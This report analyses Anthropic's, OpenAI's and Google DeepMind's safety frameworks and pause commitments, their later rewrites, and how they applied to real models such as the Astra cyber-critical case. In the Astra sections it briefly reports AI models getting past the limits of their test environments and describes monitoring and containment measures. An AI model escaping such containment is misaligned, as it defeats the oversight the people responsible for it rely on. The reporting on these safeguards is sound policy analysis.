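# Frontier AI companies' promises to pause, and whether outsiders trust them

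## What the three companies promised in 2023 and 2024

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop training a model, or to hold back its release, until stated safeguards are in place. Three of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models made such promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework (PF) that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules below come from these first versions, which all three companies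 have since replaced.

The idea came largely from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that people who disagree about AI risk could still agree on a conditional rule. The rule gives people who expect disaster soon a halt once dangerous abilities appear, and people who think the worry premature can accept it because they expect the halt never to come. It also gives a company a plan, since the company has to work out which safeguards it will need and start building them. When Anthropic announced its policy, it hoped that if every leading developer had to solve safety problems before scaling further, competition would push them all to solve those problems. The promise did little to restrict Anthropic at the time, because it judged Claude 2, its model of the day,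 to be below the level that would trigger the new safeguards. It expected the safeguards to become a difficult constraint within a year or two.

Promises to pause could lead careful companies to stop while careless ones carry on. To address this, METR would let a developer continue if rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Such provisions, called competitor clauses, became a main point of dispute in later versions. METR did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risk, and described them as a first step that companies could take before regulation.

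### How an if-then rule works

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the if-then commitment, the kind of rule on which all three frameworks are based. A company promises that if its model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before continuing, and will delay if Y is not ready.

The first step is to define X, the capability threshold. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of an AI model that advises on chemical or biological weapons. The example assumes an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

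Next the company tests the model and compares the result with the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask novices to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group who had only textbooks and search engines. Most tests are easier substitutes, such as sets of biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes might be dangerous or might just be good at biology questions. The company then has to judge which is true, and much of the discretion in the original texts lies in that judgement.

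If the model is at or near the threshold, the company checks two kinds of safeguards. One kind stops users from getting dangerous help, for instance by training the model to refuse or by monitoring what people ask. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. METR said a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even inside the company. It said a developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with that ability until its security improves. If both safeguards are ready, the developer continues.

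Training continues between tests, so a test has to trigger before a model reaches the level of concern. Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured the gap between tests in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and to leave a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the level of concern. If that level were 60 units, the trigger would be 10. A model that just missed it at 9.9 would next be tested at 39.6, still well below 60. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, with a buffer of at least sixfold. At the minimum buffer, the same model would next be tested at 59.4, just below 60. OpenAI planned to test at least whenever effective compute more than doubled, and gave no figure for a buffer.

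Anthropic did not fully meet these numbers in its first year. In an October 2024 review, it acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It judged the risk from both lapses minimal.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of required safeguards modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

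Anthropic wrote in the policy that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It used slightly softer language in the announcement, writing that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. The word "implicitly" is odd, since the policy has an explicit procedure for pausing.

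Under this procedure, if a test triggers and the next level's security measures are ready, Anthropic continues training with those measures in place. If they are not ready, it stops training while it analyses the risk. If it finds that the test was too cautious, it writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes training. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until the company has defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model has already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and convene a group including its chief executive and head of information security to consider deleting them.

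Under a separate condition, Anthropic could not release a model or let its own staff use it until expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it with its protections in place. Existing customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

It is less clear who decides that a model is "close." Anthropic created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to see that the commitments were carried out and to report to the board each quarter, but it did not specify who decides this. It also gave no one the power to override a pause. However, the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors. The board did not need the Trust's consent, so it could have rewritten the rule during a pause, but it had to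 publish the change before acting on it.

Anthropic allowed one narrow exception to its restrictions. It could envisage loosening them substantially in a "situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would be useful in the defence. It would act only in consultation with governments and would make the case public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival pulling ahead falls far short of such an emergency. A footnote adds that, in judging whether its model added to the danger, Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because another firm's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

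### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a scorecard instead of a single scale of levels. The company would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. It would grade every model both without and with safeguards.

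OpenAI set two limits based on a model's risk grade with safeguards in place. The first covered release: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The second covered further development. OpenAI could keep improving the capabilities of a model graded high, but not one graded critical, which it could only work to make safer. OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so its release limit, unlike Anthropic's, did not cover use by its own staff.

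OpenAI was far more explicit than Anthropic about who decides. Its Preparedness team would run the tests and propose a grade. A Safety Advisory Group, with members appointed by the company's leadership, would weigh the evidence and recommend a response. The chief executive or a designee would then decide, and could do so without the group. The board could reverse the decision. Changes to the framework followed the same process, so the person who could declare a threshold crossed could also approve moving it, subject to the board.

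A halt would end when added safeguards brought the grade back under the ceiling. OpenAI said that limiting access to trusted parties might count as such a safeguard. It also asked the advisory group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety, and called a pause the last resort. The ceilings are firm as written, but OpenAI clearly expected to get back under them by other means before resorting to a pause.

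### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind was the most tentative of the three. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defined seven capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covering autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The company called the document exploratory and aimed to put it into operation by early 2025, so for the first months it had few commitments in force that it could break.

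If a model triggered the tests before its safeguards were ready, the company said, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". It could therefore add protocols instead of pausing. Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise early-warning test, which might show that the model was further from the threshold than it had seemed. The company's choice was still limited, because both options served a stated aim that no model should reach a threshold without appropriate security, or go into use past one without appropriate protection against misuse.

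The word "appropriate" is the difficulty, because Google DeepMind listed graded levels of security and of protection against misuse but did not match them to its thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the other two companies specified which safeguards went with which capabilities, while Google DeepMind left the choice to be made case by case. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the response should also take account of the overall balance of benefits and risks. The company did not name anyone to judge whether a model had reached a threshold, overrule that judgement or approve changes to the framework. It promised only to review the framework periodically. The company would end a hold when it thought its safeguards were adequate, or when a better test gave it reason to think the hold was unnecessary.

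AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as defunct. Anthropic retired its first version in October 2024, and OpenAI has rewritten its framework too.

### One imagined case under the three texts

Suppose a company is partway through training a model and finds that the model can help novices make a known biological weapon. The necessary safeguards won't be ready for three months.

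At Anthropic this is an ASL-3 model, and the outcome depends on which safeguards are late. If security against theft is missing, training stops for the three months, and the company locks down the weights if the model has already passed the capability threshold. If only the protection against misuse is late, training may continue, but neither customers nor staff may use the model in the ordinary way. Anthropic had also promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model any further, so finishing the safeguards would not be enough by itself. The company could escape the pause by finding that its test had been too cautious, but this required an amendment, which had to go to the board. It could also give a small group of vetted users access for a beneficial purpose, under close oversight.

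OpenAI's rating would depend on what kind of novice the model could help. A model that gives meaningful help to someone who has taken an introductory biology course rates high, and one that does the same for anyone at all rates critical. The chief executive would decide which rating applied unless the board stepped in. At high, OpenAI would hold back release for the three months but continue development. During the wait, it might still release the model to trusted parties if that restriction brought the risk down to medium. OpenAI had also promised to harden its security by the time a model rated high, but not to halt development if it missed that deadline. At critical, it would stop work on capabilities until safeguards brought the rating down to high.

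Google DeepMind had a threshold that closely matched this case: a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. If the model had only triggered an early-warning test, the company could spend the three months building a more precise test while training continued. If the finding were solid, there would be no reason to build that test, and the company would have to hold the release to meet its stated aim. Whether it would also have to stop training depends on whether it thought its current security was appropriate, and it had set no minimum security level for this threshold.

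Only Anthropic's text clearly requires the company to stop training in the case most people would picture, where the model is dangerous and its weights are poorly guarded. OpenAI's clearly requires it to stop general release and, on the harsher reading of "novice", training too. Google DeepMind's leaves the most to be decided at the time. In real cases, the evidence was less clear than in this example, and the companies were by then working under later texts.

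### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The 16 signatories named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) included all three companies, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds. This promise was blunter than anything in Google DeepMind's own framework. But the commitments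 were voluntary, each company set its own thresholds, with outside input, and the signatories could change their approach if they explained why in public. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany it. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the resulting documents, has listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

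## How the promises were rewritten, and the dispute over it

Competitors played little part in the first versions of the three frameworks. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies added provisions that could change their own required safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

### Competitor clauses

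Anthropic widened the emergency exception in version 2.0 of its policy, published in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the new clause, which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. An ordinary commercial rival could meet this condition. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would also press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

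Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 with version 2.0 of its framework. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It replaced the 2024 promise to put work on hold or add protocols with a promise to make a response plan whenever a model triggered an early warning. It also required a governance body to approve the written case for a model's safety before general release if the model had passed a threshold. The new version was therefore firmer about release but vaguer about development. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, extended the safety review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

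OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium grades, along with the rule that a model could be released only if its risk was graded medium or lower after safeguards. Before release, a model with High capability now needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. This changed little in practice, because safeguards could already lower a model's grade enough to allow release.

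For Critical capabilities, OpenAI's table of safeguards requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The equivalent 2023 rule required a halt until safeguards had reduced the risk. On its own, the new row would let OpenAI resume once it had specified those safeguards and controls. Only the general rule about safeguards during development also requires it to meet the standard.

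OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, which required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold and set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards. OpenAI would still judge for itself whether it had met them. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it would rewrite the framework again.

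### Looser triggers at Anthropic

Anthropic also changed what would set off a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in its changelog that version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In principle this was stricter, because Anthropic now had to make a case for safety instead of waiting for a test to trigger. But it also removed the sixfold buffer, the number outsiders could most easily have checked. For use by its own staff, Anthropic dropped the requirement that expert testers fail to get dangerous help, and required access controls and monitoring instead.

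In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next safety level by the time it reached the current one, in version 2.1 of its policy. Under the first policy, Anthropic would have kept training paused until it had defined that level. The change clearly weakened the policy, because this trigger for a pause didn't depend on any difficult judgement about how dangerous a model was.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Even if that is right, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

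### The end of the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language committing the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea and led the rewriting at Anthropic. His personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains the move away from "implied unilateral commitments", which he called the biggest change (Karnofsky, 2026).

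The policy now has two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. One contains Anthropic's own plans, and the other contains its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. For itself, Anthropic plans research projects on security, thorough logging of its AI development and an externally reviewed report. Anthropic also promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

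Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lagged. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

In exchange, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals on which the company grades its own progress, and which it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

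Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months. They assess the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why the company is going ahead. If the explanation depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. That gives the Trust more power than it had in 2023.

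The remaining pause commitment is in Appendix A, which covers competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay will last until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard of similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

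None of this requires a delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It also does little to help when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and downsides are both small.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it might pause even where Appendix A did not require a pause. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, Anthropic now had to disclose when it redacted a public Risk Report, but it had to show the fully unredacted version only to at least 200 employees,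 no longer to all staff with ordinary clearance.

In version 3.4 Anthropic also refined the threshold for automated AI research, on which Appendix A depends. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its usual rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If a normal year brought the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled rate would bring about an 81-fold increase. Anthropic specified that it would not count cases where AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. Whether Appendix A will now require a delay depends largely on what Anthropic can establish about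 its competitors.

### The case for the change, and the replies

Anthropic's first premise is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. A company that makes its own models safe has achieved little if another releases an unsafe one. Williams and Freund accept this but conclude that, if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic replied in effect that it was still trying, and that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

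Karnofsky's view is bleaker than the official one. The policy describes a collective action problem, but he does not think the race is a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promises in Appendix A that depend on competitors being careful are unlikely to apply.

The next premise is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic would then be unable to do safety research on the most capable models and would lose much of its influence. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

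The pause could also have been very long. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that people generally understood the old rules to require protection from state-backed attackers once those thresholds were crossed. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. RAND has described its highest security level, Level 5, as not currently possible.

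Critics reply that a pause would be persuasive because a company that gives up revenue and its lead shows that it believes its own warnings. Williams and Freund think this could have spurred governments to act. Karnofsky answers that a company can lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous, a situation he calls the grey zone. Anthropic had been in that situation since May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

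In such conditions, he expects a pause to look alarmist and to help competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He holds these political forecasts with some reservation. He thinks a unilateral pause could become the right choice, and has written privately about when it would, but doesn't trust himself to define the circumstances in advance.

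Karnofsky's argument about incentives inside the company is stronger, because he saw them firsthand. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

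Removing the penalty should make it easier for a company to report danger honestly, but it also gives the company less reason to avoid creating danger. Williams and Freund doubt that a company that admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while defending a release would face anything like the reaction to a broken pause commitment. A company that no longer needs to deny that its model is dangerous may still be tempted to argue that the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. The requirement for board and Trust approval guards against this, as long as the company admits how much it relies on the argument.

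The angriest dispute was about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, collected the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's commitment to pause. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been describing the conditions at the time, and had not promised that they would never change.

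The texts partly support both sides. The first policy did promise a pause, but the board could amend it. Hubinger was defending the wording of that version, which lacked the broader competitor clause. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the rule.

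Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund worry that they will now copy its weaker commitments without the new reports. Karnofsky expects little harm from this because he does not believe that any leading company would have paused for long under such a policy anyway. He hopes that outsiders will compare the companies' reports and push those with poor reports to improve. Not every weaker commitment can be copied from Anthropic's version 3.0, however, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made their safeguards depend partly on competitors about a year before it.

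### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to view it more positively. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why and offered something in return. They preferred the last option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

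Their preference depends on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, so losing the commitment mattered less to them than to people who had believed in it. In return, they gained information that no other leading company provided. Anthropic's Risk Reports would explain in a structured way why the company was going ahead, and would cover internal models. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

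They still had reservations because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and has to get an outside review only in narrow circumstances. They thought it could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, for example minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

Karnofsky rejected the option of publishing the new reports while keeping Anthropic's pause commitment. He thought that the people writing each report would be under constant pressure to argue that Anthropic was below its thresholds or had met its requirements, and that staff would not know whether to work towards the Roadmap's achievable goals or the old policy's much harder ones.

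### Proposals for joint rules

By the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would apply to everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The company's Roadmap of 19 October included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027 according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that rules against deploying dangerous models might not be enough without measures on the speed of research.

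Amodei (2026) then outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and govern the pace of the most capable models more generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

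As a first step, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap fits the reasoning behind version 3.0, under which a company does less on its own than it would accept as a rule for everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticized the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

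OpenAI called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 September. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under their proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up.

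This resembles the if-then rule of 2023, except that the companies would share the thresholds instead of each setting its own. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had urged industry limits that could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Because perplexity reflects general predictive skill, the companies would still have to agree on which dangers come with each level and which safeguards to require.

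## What the companies did when a threshold came near

By the end of 2026, each of the three companies had trained a model that reached or approached one of its own thresholds. Judging each case means asking what the company's rule required at the time, what the company did, what it gave up, and whether outsiders could check. It also matters whether the company held back because a rule required it or because it chose to, since a company can reverse a choice without breaking a promise.

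### Two early cases without a pause

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it had. Its policy at the time required the safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic released the model without a pause.

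The new safeguards were a modest burden for Anthropic. It added filters that block a narrow range of questions about weapons and tightened access to the model's weights. Outsiders could test the filters by trying to get past them, but they had to take the security of the weights largely on trust. Anthropic had narrowed the weight-security part of its standard eight days earlier.

Google DeepMind's case was milder. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. The company disclosed in the model card, a document describing a model and its test results, that Gemini had passed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks but not the threshold itself. At that level, the framework required only a response plan. Google DeepMind said it had made one, which involved testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, and the model stayed available throughout.

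The dispute was about when Google told people about its tests. It published the first model card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later in April, so the public was using the model before outsiders could read about the tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. It had earlier explained the missing card by calling the March version experimental.

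### OpenAI and Astra

The first real test of a rule about halting development came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had graded its earlier models High, one level below, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

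OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and set up automated monitoring of its work as an agent. The company paused "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" the new requirements (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). Work that met them could continue, and OpenAI kept testing the model. Its pauses that August and September followed security incidents in which AI models got past the limits of their test or research environments.

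On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a second, wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese article *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* that the pause applied to the newest models intended for release and that some of the work had already resumed. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the slowdown would affect later releases.

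*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that day, refers to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. OpenAI confirmed the grade only on 1 September, though some reports, including Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026), treated it as settled by the earlier date. *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean developer forum's write-up of OpenAI's confirmation, notes that the grade requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

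OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly, but to restrict its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. The model was out by the next day, four weeks after the first pause, and Fadilpašić (2026) covered the release that day in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

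### Whether OpenAI kept to its rule

At the Critical grade, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Read strictly, this requirement did not apply until 1 September, because before then OpenAI had only failed to rule out a Critical grade. On that reading, the August pauses were precautions that went beyond what OpenAI had promised.

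A sceptic could answer that Astra may already have been Critical in early August, before OpenAI finished grading it. In that case, the row called for a halt to its development, and OpenAI stopped only part of it. OpenAI's best defence is that it set out stronger controls when it announced the pause, and the row lets development resume once suitable controls exist on paper. That defence probably works, but only because the row is so easy to satisfy. The framework's general rule is more demanding, since it requires the safeguards to be in place during development. OpenAI's decision to stop the work that fell short of those safeguards fits that rule fairly well.

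The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to the framework, and most of that pause looks voluntary. Altman's remark about later releases suggests that the run was for a successor to Astra, and OpenAI cited both the security incidents and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

For release, the framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged whether they did. The 2023 version would have required OpenAI to conclude that safeguards, which could include restricted access, had lowered the risk two grades, from critical to medium.

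Constantin thought that the steps of 7 August followed the framework's rules. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that the companies had spent more than a year urging everyone else to adopt safeguards they hadn't adopted themselves, and that they needed real outside oversight. Nick Mo, who runs another security firm, argued that restricting legitimate customers only made defence harder, because openly available models already had similar abilities. OpenAI acknowledged to Fried that its limits would block some useful defensive work.

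The precautions had real drawbacks, though their combined effect is hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Users of Astra could expect the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The timing was also commercially awkward. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had disclosed more than $11.5 billion. It is hard to tell from outside how much Astra's release was delayed.

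Verification was weakest for the pauses themselves. The system card includes evaluations of Astra's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the Institute also evaluated how well people can monitor the model. Outsiders can learn about the finished model from these tests, but can't use them to confirm which training runs OpenAI stopped, or why. Some of the online commenters Liu quotes wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that this happened with Astra, but an outsider would have had trouble telling if it had.

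### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The earlier pause, disclosed on 18 August, had covered only some reinforcement learning.

The pause was not a response to a newly announced threshold. But if the models involved were at Astra's level, as the most capable ones presumably were, the rule about safeguards during development gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop once it doubted its containment. Whether the rule required the pause depends on how serious the lapse was, which only OpenAI could judge.

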